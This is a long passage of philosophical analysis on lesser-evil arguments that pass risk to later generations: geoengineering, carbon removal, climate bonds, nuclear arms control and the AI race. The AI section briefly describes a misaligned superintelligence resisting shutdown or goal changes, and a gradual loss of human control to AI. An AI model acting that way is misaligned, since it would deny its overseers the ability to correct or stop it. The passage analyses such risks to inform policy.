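If governments cut emissions too slowly, later generations will have to cope with the result. People alive today could respond by developing a way to dim sunlight, by counting on later people to take carbon out of the air, or by funding today's emissions cuts with debt that later people must repay. Any of these might leave later people better off than doing nothing would, but it could also become a shadow solution if people today treat it as a reason to do less themselves.

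### The case for "arming the future"

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would act like the haze from a large volcanic eruption. The cooling that follows such eruptions inspired the idea, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. Mount Pinatubo, for example, slightly cooled the planet after it erupted in 1991.

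Most experts long thought deliberately manipulating the climate would be a mistake. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a climate scientist and Nobel laureate, reopened the question. He still thought cutting emissions was "by far the preferred way" to deal with climate change, but he called the hope that the world would do so "a pious wish". Global emissions had risen by almost 30 per cent between 1990 and 2005.

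Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out the reasoning in nine steps:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. Governments have made little progress on it in about fifteen years.
3. There is little reason to expect better soon.
4. Without much better progress, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably at least fifty years from now.
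5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So people who face that choice should choose geoengineering.
8. They will not have the option unless serious research starts soon.
9. So research should start now.

This is a lesser-evil argument, which defends a bad option because the likely alternative is worse. It appeals even to people who dislike geoengineering, because its defenders can agree that they have good reason to. Particles in the stratosphere would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic. They also fall out of the air quickly, so someone would have to keep replacing them for decades or even centuries. In the scenario Gardiner considers, the particles would be offsetting 2 to 6°C of warming. If the spraying stopped, that warming would return quickly, and he thinks its speed would probably make it worse than the original warming. So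 a generation that starts spraying may leave later generations no safe way to stop.

### Gardiner's objections

Gardiner thinks step 4 offers too few options by listing only two. If we see a child drowning in a pond, we should pull the child out at once, but if we expect children to fall in, we can build a wall beforehand. Governments that will not regulate emissions could still fund a huge programme to make clean energy very cheap. They could also help people through an emergency by stockpiling solar panels or setting up an international scheme for climate refugees. If supporters of the argument reply that these measures are politically hopeless too, Gardiner asks why anyone should expect modest research on geoengineering to do better.

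Gardiner also objects to the word "we" in claims about what "we" may have to choose, because the people who fail to cut emissions now are mostly not the people who will face the choice. Preparing for an emergency is admirable, but preparing others for an emergency that one is about to cause is not admirable in the same way. He argues that people whose moral failure endangers others must do more than offer them an evil option. They should help to find better options and pay compensation, perhaps through a large fund. They might even have to try risky geoengineering on themselves, so that later people do not have to. They owe still more if they let the crisis develop partly because they knew that others would have to deal with it.

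Research might also make the emergency more likely, because politicians who expect a rescue may feel less pressure to cut emissions. Whether it does is an empirical question, but even if it does, research could still reduce the expected harm. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an emergency that would do 100 units of harm, and that research would allow geoengineering to reduce the harm to 60. If the chance stayed the same, research would lower the expected harm from 20 to 12. If research also raised the chance to 30 per cent, the expected harm would be 18, still less than 20. Research would increase the expected harm only if it raised the chance above one in three.

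Gardiner tests the form of the argument with a parody. In it, climate change may one day force a family to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Since fighting is the lesser evil and takes practice, the parents should take the children out of school now and train them for combat in a fortified camp. Gardiner thinks that devoting oneself to this plan while there is still time to prevent the chaos would evade responsibility. The parody works against people who would prepare instead of preventing, but it is weaker against a modest research budget, which is a small precaution that need not replace prevention.

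Gardiner's most unusual objection draws on William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which the Nazis will kill both of a mother's children unless she chooses one to save. He suggests that making such a choice can permanently mar a person's life, even if the choice is justified. If so, forcing later people to choose which innocents to harm would be a special wrong, beyond the harm itself. Svoboda, in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, replies that treating a climate emergency as a true moral dilemma depends on the controversial claim that such dilemmas exist. It might also leave people in an emergency without guidance about what to do. But Gardiner's complaint against those who cause the emergency doesn't depend on that claim, because forcing someone to choose between two disasters is wrong even if it is obvious which one to choose.

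### What defenders of research can say

Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended geoengineering research partly because it would "weed out bad proposals". He wanted scientists to agree not to test or deploy anything in the meantime. Some researchers who sympathised with him expected to find that no good proposal existed, which would also be useful to know. Others now want small outdoor experiments. Physics Today describes one that would release about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aircraft emits in one flight.

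Gardiner doubts that research would stay separate from deployment. Big projects tend to continue once people have spent money on them and built institutions to promote them, and a government could use published results whatever scientists had agreed. These are good reasons for strict rules and for a body with the power to end a programme, but they don't show that doing no research would be safer, because a desperate government might try geoengineering anyway, with less idea of what could go wrong.

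Gardiner's objections to geoengineering research leave a reasonable case for some research, but they refute the idea that research is all the living owe later generations. Similarly, a landlord who refuses to repair dangerous wiring still helps his tenants by fitting a fire escape, and they would be foolish to reject it because his motives are bad. But he still has to repair the wiring, and the fire escape doesn't excuse any delay.

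### Public money and a private company

Research has grown quickly since two American projects failed in 2024. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, Harvard researchers gave up a plan to release chalk-like particles from a balloon, and the city council of Alameda, California, halted a test of a method for brightening clouds. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the Stratosphere* reports that funding almost tripled in 2025. The sums it lists for that year total about €127 million. About half came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, and two-fifths went to a single company, Stardust Solutions.

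ARIA is paying for five outdoor experiments. One pumps seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, and three study ways to make clouds more reflective. The fifth exposes milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and brings all of it back. The ice trials have begun in Nunavut, Canada, and will run for three winters, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (2026). As of April, ARIA (2026) had not confirmed any site in Britain. Before any experiment there, the researchers must consult local people, publish an independent assessment of its environmental and legal effects, and get approval from an oversight committee and ARIA's chief executive.

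Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $75 million and lobbied the US Congress, according to the newsletter review *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*. It hopes particles will be deployed in the stratosphere by the end of the decade, and plans to earn its money from government contracts. Politico reported in 2025 that the company had told investors about outdoor experiments it had never made public. Stardust told SRM360, for its *Outdoor Experiments* page, that the experiments only checked measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows. The company disclosed details of its particles in May 2026 (Geoengineering News, 2026, *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle*). One of the accompanying papers describes spraying as an "interim measure" while emissions fall.

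Stardust's plans make Gardiner's worry about momentum more serious, because its investors will probably get their money back only if governments decide to spray. ARIA, by contrast, can cancel an experiment without going out of business. Cynthia Scharf, of the think tank Center for Future Generations, told DW that she worries about large sums of unaccountable private money. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* reports calls in the European Union for a moratorium on deployment.

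If governments followed the company's timetable and started spraying by 2030, the people who made the decision would face the first risks themselves. That answers part of Gardiner's complaint about handing a dangerous tool to others. But spraying would be "interim" only if emissions fell. Otherwise later generations would inherit both the carbon dioxide and the need to keep spraying.

### Counting on carbon removal

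Governments can also leave later generations to remove carbon dioxide from the air. One method is to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. Plans to limit warming can include such removal long before anyone carries it out, which reduces the effort they require today.

Suppose the world emits 40 units of carbon dioxide a year and can emit another 400 before warming passes an agreed limit. If emissions fall by the same amount every year, they must reach zero in twenty years, which means cutting 2 units each year. If planners assume that later people will remove 200 units, present people can emit 600 and take thirty years to reach zero. The yearly cut then shrinks by a third, to 1.33 units, although nobody has removed anything yet.

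Discounting makes the assumption even more attractive. If removing a tonne will cost $200 in fifty years, the present value of that cost is about $14 at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5 per cent and about $100 at Stern's 1.4 per cent. A planner who uses the higher rate and looks for the cheapest plan will put off any emissions cut that costs more than $14 a tonne now.

Net-zero pledges account for half of the one-degree improvement in the UN Environment Programme's 2025 figures. Countries can meet these pledges partly through carbon removal, so some of that half a degree may depend on removal that later governments will have to organise and pay for.

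The philosopher Henry Shue argues in *Climate dreaming* that relying on carbon removal transfers risk to later generations. The living save the cost of faster cuts whether or not removal proves cheap and safe, but if it fails, later people will have to live with the extra warming. Even successful removal might come too late, because delay can trigger irreversible damage. Growing enough plants to remove the carbon could also take land that poor people need for food. Shue thinks the idea is popular because it lets people put off expensive action without losing their self-respect. They can make some symbolic cuts and tell themselves that removal is buying time, even though later generations will have to use that time well.

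Carbon removal isn't wrong in itself, since some emissions will be very hard to eliminate and there is already too much carbon dioxide in the air. The problem arises when removal replaces rapid cuts instead of adding to them. In the example above, a generation that cuts 2 units a year and also pays to develop removal gives its successors some extra protection. If it cuts only 1.33 units, it is relying on removal before knowing whether removal will work.

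### Efficiency without sacrifice

John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley think governments have failed to cut emissions because they expect cuts to require a sacrifice. In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), they propose a way to cut emissions now that they argue requires no sacrifice from anyone.

They imagine two islands. Factories on Windward Island produce smog that blows onto Leeward Island. The people of Leeward would gladly pay their neighbours to pollute less, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. Windward, however, regularly floats gifts downwind. It could reduce the smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation, and both islands could be better off. The living likewise leave later generations pollution, but also roads, cities and natural resources. They can pay for cleaner air by leaving less of the other things.

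Suppose people alive today plan to invest 100 units in roads and factories, and each unit will be worth 3 to later people. They then move 20 of those units into wind farms and insulation, where each unit prevents 8 units of climate damage. People alive today consume as much as before. Later people lose roads and factories worth 60 units but avoid 160 units of damage, so they gain 100.

A new World Climate Bank would sell bonds lasting as long as 300 years. It would spend the money on clean energy and on compensating people who lose from the change, including consumers who pay more for energy and owners of coal and oil that must stay in the ground. When the bonds fell due, future governments would repay future investors, so the debt itself would only move money between people living at that time. Later people would instead lose by inheriting fewer roads and factories, because investors who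 bought the bonds would have had less to put into ordinary projects.

Broome and Foley say the living have no right to compensation for cutting their emissions, and that the best outcome would require the living to make a sacrifice. They recommend the plan anyway, without claiming it is fair, because long experience of climate talks has convinced them that governments will not accept a sacrifice.

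A climate policy also changes who will be born, so it is hard to say that each future person gains from it. In *Efficiency and Future Generations*, Broome offers a new definition of efficiency that avoids this problem, but he admits that the new definition makes the economic argument less significant in practice.

### Is it extortion?

In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (2017), Gardiner worries that plans of this kind risk intergenerational extortion. Extortion, roughly, means demanding payment for not doing something that one has no right to do. He warns that if protecting the future always has to profit the living, this encourages extortion as well as tolerating it. Broome and Foley come close to describing extortion themselves when they say that if a person harms someone every day until the victim pays for it to stop, the payment leaves both better off, but the injustice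 remains.

The charge is strongest when it concerns the price. Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and this standard puts almost no limit on what the living may take. In the example above, they could cut ordinary investment by another 33 units and spend the money on themselves. Later people would lose another 99 units but still be 1 unit better off than if the living had kept polluting. The next generation could do the same, and would get more by threatening greater damage. Later people could not refuse, because they would not be there when the living set the terms.

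The charge is much weaker against poor people who have emitted little. A family that can barely afford fuel is not holding anyone to ransom if it needs help with a higher energy bill, and Broome and Foley want the poor and those with low emissions to get most of the present generation's gains. It is also not always wrong for later people to share a cost. If they will be richer, and people alive now already leave them more than justice requires, people alive now may reasonably leave a little less. Finally, the accusation applies to those who refuse to do their duty, not to Broome and Foley, who are giving advice about how to deal with that refusal, much as someone might advise a family to pay a kidnapper's ransom.

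The proposal lacks a limit on the price and someone to enforce it. A government could say it was borrowing for the climate, then spend most of the money on tax cuts and build only a few wind farms. Later people would still face the warming and would also have fewer roads. Broome and Foley suggest that countries should have to belong to the bank to join the World Trade Organization, which would discourage them from leaving the bank. This would help protect bondholders, but later people would also need a fixed limit on compensation and independent checks on how the bank spent its money.

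### When a lesser-evil argument is sound

These cases suggest several conditions that a lesser-evil argument has to meet:

- The greater evil is likely enough to justify preparing for it, and outsiders can check the evidence.
- No better option is available to the person making the argument.
- The lesser evil would reduce the total harm, even after allowing for its side effects and for any increase it causes in the chance of an emergency.
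- Its supporters can justify it to the people who would bear the harm, and give them a say where possible.

Whether a better option is available depends on who is speaking. Crutzen had no power over the world's emissions, so he had to treat the failure of governments as a fact to plan around. But when a government that could cut its emissions and won't argues that emissions are not falling, it is describing its own choice. An argument that is a good reason coming from a scientist can therefore be an excuse coming from a president. The same distinction matters when AI companies defend building dangerous systems as the lesser evil.

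People can learn only what to do next from even a sound argument, and they still have obligations for having helped to create the danger. They must go on trying to prevent it, accept a fair share of the burden and risk, and not profit from the emergency. They also owe compensation to those they harm. Existential risk differs from most climate damage in this respect, because nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. A government whose careless laboratories had raised the risk of a deadly pandemic might be right to build refuges to help some people survive. But it could not leave the rest of what it owed until later, so it would have to meet that debt in advance by making the laboratories safe.

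## Nuclear weapons: a race that outlasted its first reason

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs began with a strong lesser-evil argument. In 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes such bombs possible, and the German government started a uranium research programme the following spring. According to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb, in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), the scientists reasoned that Hitler might win the war if he got the bomb first, and that only the threat of immediate retaliation could stop him from using it.

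This fear drove the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb with British help. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was getting nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it too risky to rely on a lack of evidence. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, describes the team of soldiers and scientists that went into Europe to find out more. In Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, they found documents that their chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable" evidence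 that Germany had no atomic weapons. Goudsmit was less certain at the time than he later sounded, and Groves kept his doubts until the Allies captured the German scientists in the spring of 1945.

### Why the work continued

Rotblat asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on the decision, lists the reasons others gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he says, had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

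This is one man's memory, forty years later, of colleagues who had chosen differently. Some of the reasons he lists are also much better than others. Ending the war with Japan was a serious aim, but it required a new justification, because Japan had no atomic bomb to deter and the Allies would now be building a weapon to use first.

People who accept a dangerous project for one reason should decide again whether to continue when that reason disappears. Many of Rotblat's colleagues put the decision off. Some wanted to wait until after the first test to join any debate about using the bomb, and others until after the war. Each delay made it easier to finish the work and harder to influence what followed. This is a plausible case of moral corruption, at least among those who had joined only because of Germany.

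### The alternatives in the Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret report on what the bomb would mean for world politics. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, confirmed that fear of Germany had been the "main motivation" for American scientists. They then explained why the United States could not make itself safe by staying ahead:

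- Secrecy would fail within a few years, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics.
- No country could control all the world's uranium.
- A larger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be more tempted to strike first.

The Franck Report concluded that real protection required an international agreement under which inspectors would ration uranium or account for every pound of it. To make one more likely, it proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If no agreement could be reached, it argued, the United States should keep the bomb secret for as long as possible, because using it on Japan would start the arms race early.

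Later that month, a panel of senior scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The panel may have been right, and nobody can know whether a demonstration would have led to a treaty. But the report shows that people inside the project foresaw the arms race and proposed ways to avoid it before anyone had used the weapon. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

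### Each side's reasons, and everyone else's risk

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority for atomic energy and the disposal of all existing bombs once adequate controls were agreed. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the negotiations failed. Both governments then adopted the argument that had brought Rotblat into the project, that a country needs the bomb to stop an enemy from using one. American leaders feared the large Soviet armies in Europe, and Soviet leaders faced a rival that had already destroyed two cities. Each side thought it was safer with the bomb, whatever the other did, although both might have been safer if neither had it.

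Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By the start of 2026 there were about 12,187, of which Russia had 5,420 and the United States 5,042. The other seven nuclear states have so far been satisfied with at most a few hundred each, so deterrence alone does not explain why the two largest arsenals grew so big. A superpower could reply that it needed spare weapons in case a surprise attack destroyed most of them, but China faced both superpowers with a small arsenal.

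Most of the people at risk had no part in these decisions. Johannes Kattan, writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review, cites estimates that a Russian attack would directly kill between 30 million and more than 100 million Americans. He expects most deaths in a large nuclear war to come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. People in South America, Africa and Australia might escape direct attack but still go hungry. Even so, Kattan thinks human extinction is unlikely. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century.

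### How well the storm analysis fits

The global storm partly fits nuclear weapons. The effects of a nuclear war would spread across the world, and no authority can force a nuclear state to disarm. But agency is much less fragmented than for the climate. Two presidents can sign a treaty covering most of the world's warheads, and each can use satellites to count the other's missile silos.

The intergenerational storm is weaker too, because the people who rely on nuclear weapons could die in a nuclear war. They can still pass on the risk that remains after their deaths. Kattan cites a personal estimate by Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, of a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. Nobody has data to confirm this figure, and the true risk rises and falls with politics. But if the risk stayed at 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years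 would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Period | Chance of at least one nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 2% |
| 30 years | 14% |
| 100 years | 39% |
| 300 years | 78% |

A president gets the benefit of deterrence immediately and has a 98 per cent chance of leaving office after four years without a nuclear war. The next president can reason the same way. If each thirty-year generation instead halved the yearly risk it inherited, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would level off at about 26 per cent.

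These are risks of nuclear war, and perhaps very few nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. If Rohlfing's and Ord's guesses were both right, only about one in 400 would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

A 14 per cent risk over thirty years is large enough to give living people a selfish reason to disarm together. This makes the nuclear race closer to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma than to the Pure Intergenerational Problem, in which the first generation gains nothing from an agreement. Each generation still passes the buck by leaving the next one warheads, factories and a rivalry that makes it dangerous for one country to disarm alone. Later generations then resemble Gardiner's generation D, which had to pollute to survive.

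Nuclear weapons also involve the other two storms, the ecological and the theoretical. Nuclear winter would kill animals and plants as well as people, and moral theorists still disagree about whether it can be right to threaten to kill millions of innocent people to prevent a war.

### Did deterrence protect future people?

Defenders of nuclear weapons argue that deterrence benefits later generations. The great powers fought two world wars in the thirty years before 1945 and have not fought another since. Another such war might have destroyed the cities where people born after 1945 grew up, or killed many of their parents before they were born. If this peace is due to nuclear weapons, later generations have inherited a benefit along with the risk.

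The strength of this argument depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1 per cent chance each year of a conventional world war that killed 60 million people. The expected loss would be 600,000 lives a year. If nuclear weapons removed this danger but created a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a war that killed a billion people, the expected loss would be 5 million lives a year, more than eight times as high. If the nuclear risk were only 0.05 per cent, the expected loss would be 500,000 lives a year, and deterrence would be slightly safer than having no nuclear weapons.

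We can't tell from the long peace which figure is closer. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the first Soviet test would be about 68 per cent. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it would still be 46 per cent. A conventional war would also leave more people and institutions able to rebuild than a nuclear war would, so the comparison understates what nuclear weapons put at risk.

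A better reply is that even successful deterrence would not justify everything governments did to achieve it. If a few hundred warheads were enough to prevent a war, later people had no reason to be grateful for the other tens of thousands. The deterrence defence is stronger against one country disarming while its rival stays armed, since that might make war more likely, but it gives neither side a reason to refuse cuts that both can verify.

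### Nuclear waste

Long-lived nuclear waste is a purer case of leaving a danger to later generations. The generation that makes a bomb or runs a reactor gets the security or the electricity, and people thousands of years later still have to keep the waste out of their water. They get nothing in return, and the people who made the waste will never face most of the danger.

Disarmament leaves a similar burden. Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. Half of the plutonium-239 in them will still be there in 24,000 years. Nuclear waste fits Gardiner's model best, but it is much less dangerous than the warheads, because a leak would be very unlikely to end humanity.

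### Article VI: a promise without a date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, rests on a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article VI committed every member, including the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. International inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise, but Article VI sets no deadline or target for disarmament, and no inspectors check compliance with it.

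The world's arsenals kept growing for sixteen years after the treaty took effect. They have since shrunk by about 83 per cent, which has made a full-scale war less destructive for both present and future people. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, so recent agreements account for little of the reduction. The end of the Cold War made those cuts possible, and inspections helped each side trust that the other was making them too.

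The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), all nine nuclear states are modernising their arsenals. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding faster than any other country, and France announced an increase in March 2026.

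Article VI is therefore much like a shadow solution. The nuclear powers got an immediate limit on new rivals and postponed their own part of the bargain indefinitely. The treaty as a whole is better than that. Its inspections and the promise not to build bombs have probably kept the number of nuclear states down, which protects both present and future people. Article VI also hasn't stopped other countries from asking for more. A growing majority of states reject nuclear weapons, and many have joined a treaty that bans them.

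### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia had stopped inspections and the required data exchanges in 2023, though both sides said they were keeping to the limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026).

Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to seek new talks quickly and to restore contact between their armed forces. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that has now passed. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said on 28 September that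 talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had met in New York that spring to review it, and on 22 May they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran, so the failure is not clear evidence that the nuclear powers refused to disarm. But negotiators had already weakened the text. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last draft no longer called directly on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START.

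Each government has a respectable reason for the delay. The United States says a treaty without China makes no sense while China's arsenal is growing so fast. China answers that it would be unfair to include a country with far fewer warheads. Russia wants any wider agreement to cover Britain and France.

The United States and Russia could still have kept New START's limits for another year while they argued about China. President Putin offered to do this in September 2025. President Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Without inspections, an extension would have been weaker than the original treaty. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said that American intelligence could detect violations by itself, and Washington had never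 accused Russia of exceeding the limits.

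## Advanced AI: how far the analysis fits

Private companies lead the race to build advanced AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear race from the start. Gardiner lists AI as a plausible perfect moral storm, but one of the component storms may be strong for the climate and weak for AI, so each needs to be checked separately.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might cause human extinction. One is accident or misuse. Researchers have shown that a program for finding medicines can easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, and similar tools might help someone design a deadlier virus. The other is loss of control. People might build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, and give it goals that do not quite match what they want. It might then resist being switched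 off or having its goals changed, because either would prevent it from achieving its current goals.

### The storms one by one

The effects of advanced AI fit the global storm well. An engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI would not stay in the country where it started, so a company in one city can put everyone at risk. Agency is much less fragmented than for the climate, because only a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, can afford to take part. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the race as a contest between two states, since so few places have the necessary computers and talent. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions the possibility that dangerous systems will one day run on ordinary consumer hardware, and agency would then be highly fragmented.

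Institutions for controlling AI are weak, and no international authority can set and enforce a worldwide limit on how dangerous an AI system may be. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which rivals would all slow down. Governments can use satellites to count another country's missile silos, but they have no established way to verify that it has stopped developing advanced AI.

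The intergenerational storm is weaker for advanced AI than for climate change. The profits and new medicines come early, but the disaster may come early too and kill the people who took the risk. This gives them a selfish reason for caution that people burning coal did not have. Selfish people will still accept riskier gambles than humanity should, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds.

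Better safety techniques may therefore not reduce the danger. Suppose a company will launch a system only if the risk of disaster is below 25 per cent. If the risk is 30 per cent, the company doesn't launch, and the system puts nobody in danger. If researchers then reduce the risk to 20 per cent, the company launches and exposes everyone to that risk.

The intergenerational storm fits much better if people lose control slowly. One generation might let AI systems run its banks because the systems do it better than people. The next might hand over its courts and armies, and a third might be unable to reverse any of these decisions. The first two would enjoy the better services and leave the third with a loss it never chose. This is ordinary buck-passing. The victims would exist, so their complaint would not depend on whether never being born can be a loss.

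Kaas (2024), in *The perfect technological storm*, uses a similar metaphor for a different problem. He argues that people give up responsibility for decisions made with AI because they can't see how it reaches its results, they trust it too much, and it is unclear who is responsible when it goes wrong. He calls this "moral complacency". For example, a bank clerk might refuse a loan because the software advised it, without being able to explain why. This can happen without a race, a conflict between generations or any risk of extinction. But complacency could make a slow loss of control more likely, since people who no longer question a machine's decisions may not notice when they need to take them back.

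The ecological storm applies more to some kinds of disaster than to others. An AI that took over land and energy for its own purposes would harm animals as well as people, but a virus that infected only humans would leave most animals unharmed.

The theoretical storm is at least as strong for AI as for the climate. AI raises the familiar difficulty about people who will never exist, and adds another about large benefits. Some people hope superintelligence will cure every disease and reverse ageing. Gardiner's principle is against risking catastrophe for modest benefits, so it does not settle whether a small risk would be acceptable for benefits this large.

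### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of the global part of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability (how good it is at building AI) and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

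A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing benefits the team only if its AI is safe and it minds losing, so the expected gain is 0.01 × safety × enmity. But if the team would have won anyway, lowering safety makes a disaster 0.01 more likely. With *n* equal teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the expected loss is 0.01/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level is 1/(*n* × enmity). Teams choose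 that level, or total safety if the figure is 1 or more, so two teams with full enmity choose 0.5.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

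More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases it too, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. The danger falls when skill matters more relative to cutting corners. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, for example, two hostile teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would choose total safety.

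The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that each team chooses its safety level only once. An enmity of 1 is also extreme, since few people would say that a rival's safe success was as bad as human extinction. The teams consider only what happens to themselves, so the model shows how rivalry can endanger everyone but leaves out any separate conflict with later generations.

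### Three possible games

Researchers have more recently asked whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma at all. In this invented example, companies A and B can each race or pause. Before counting the danger, each gets 6 if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each company that races also creates an expected loss from disaster, which both bear in full. The table shows A's results for three sizes of that loss, and B's results are the mirror image.

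| | Loss of 2: prisoner's dilemma | Loss of 5: stag hunt | Loss of 20: winning is a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A races, B pauses | 8 | 5 | −10 |
| A pauses, B races | −2 | −5 | −20 |
| Both race | 2 | −4 | −34 |

If the loss is 2, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If the loss is 5, A prefers to pause if B pauses (6 against 5) but to race if B races (−4 against −5), so the companies need to trust each other in order to both pause. If the loss is 20, A should pause even if B races, because racing too would make a terrible danger worse.

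That last result depends on each racer adding to the danger. If one racer created the whole danger and a second added nothing, A would face the loss of 20 as soon as B raced. A would then get −14 by racing and −20 by pausing, so it would race even if the disaster were larger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a similar model, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is.

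Roussel and colleagues find that all three situations are possible between states. Some of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The team assumes that a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. As a simplified example, suppose two equal states would each have an even chance of winning safely if both paused, and a state racing alone would be sure to win unless it caused a catastrophe. Let a safe win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Pausing together is then worth 0.5 to each state, and racing alone is worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe. A state will therefore keep to a joint pause only if it thinks a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser would still get 0.4, for instance by sharing in new medicines, this threshold falls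 to 1.

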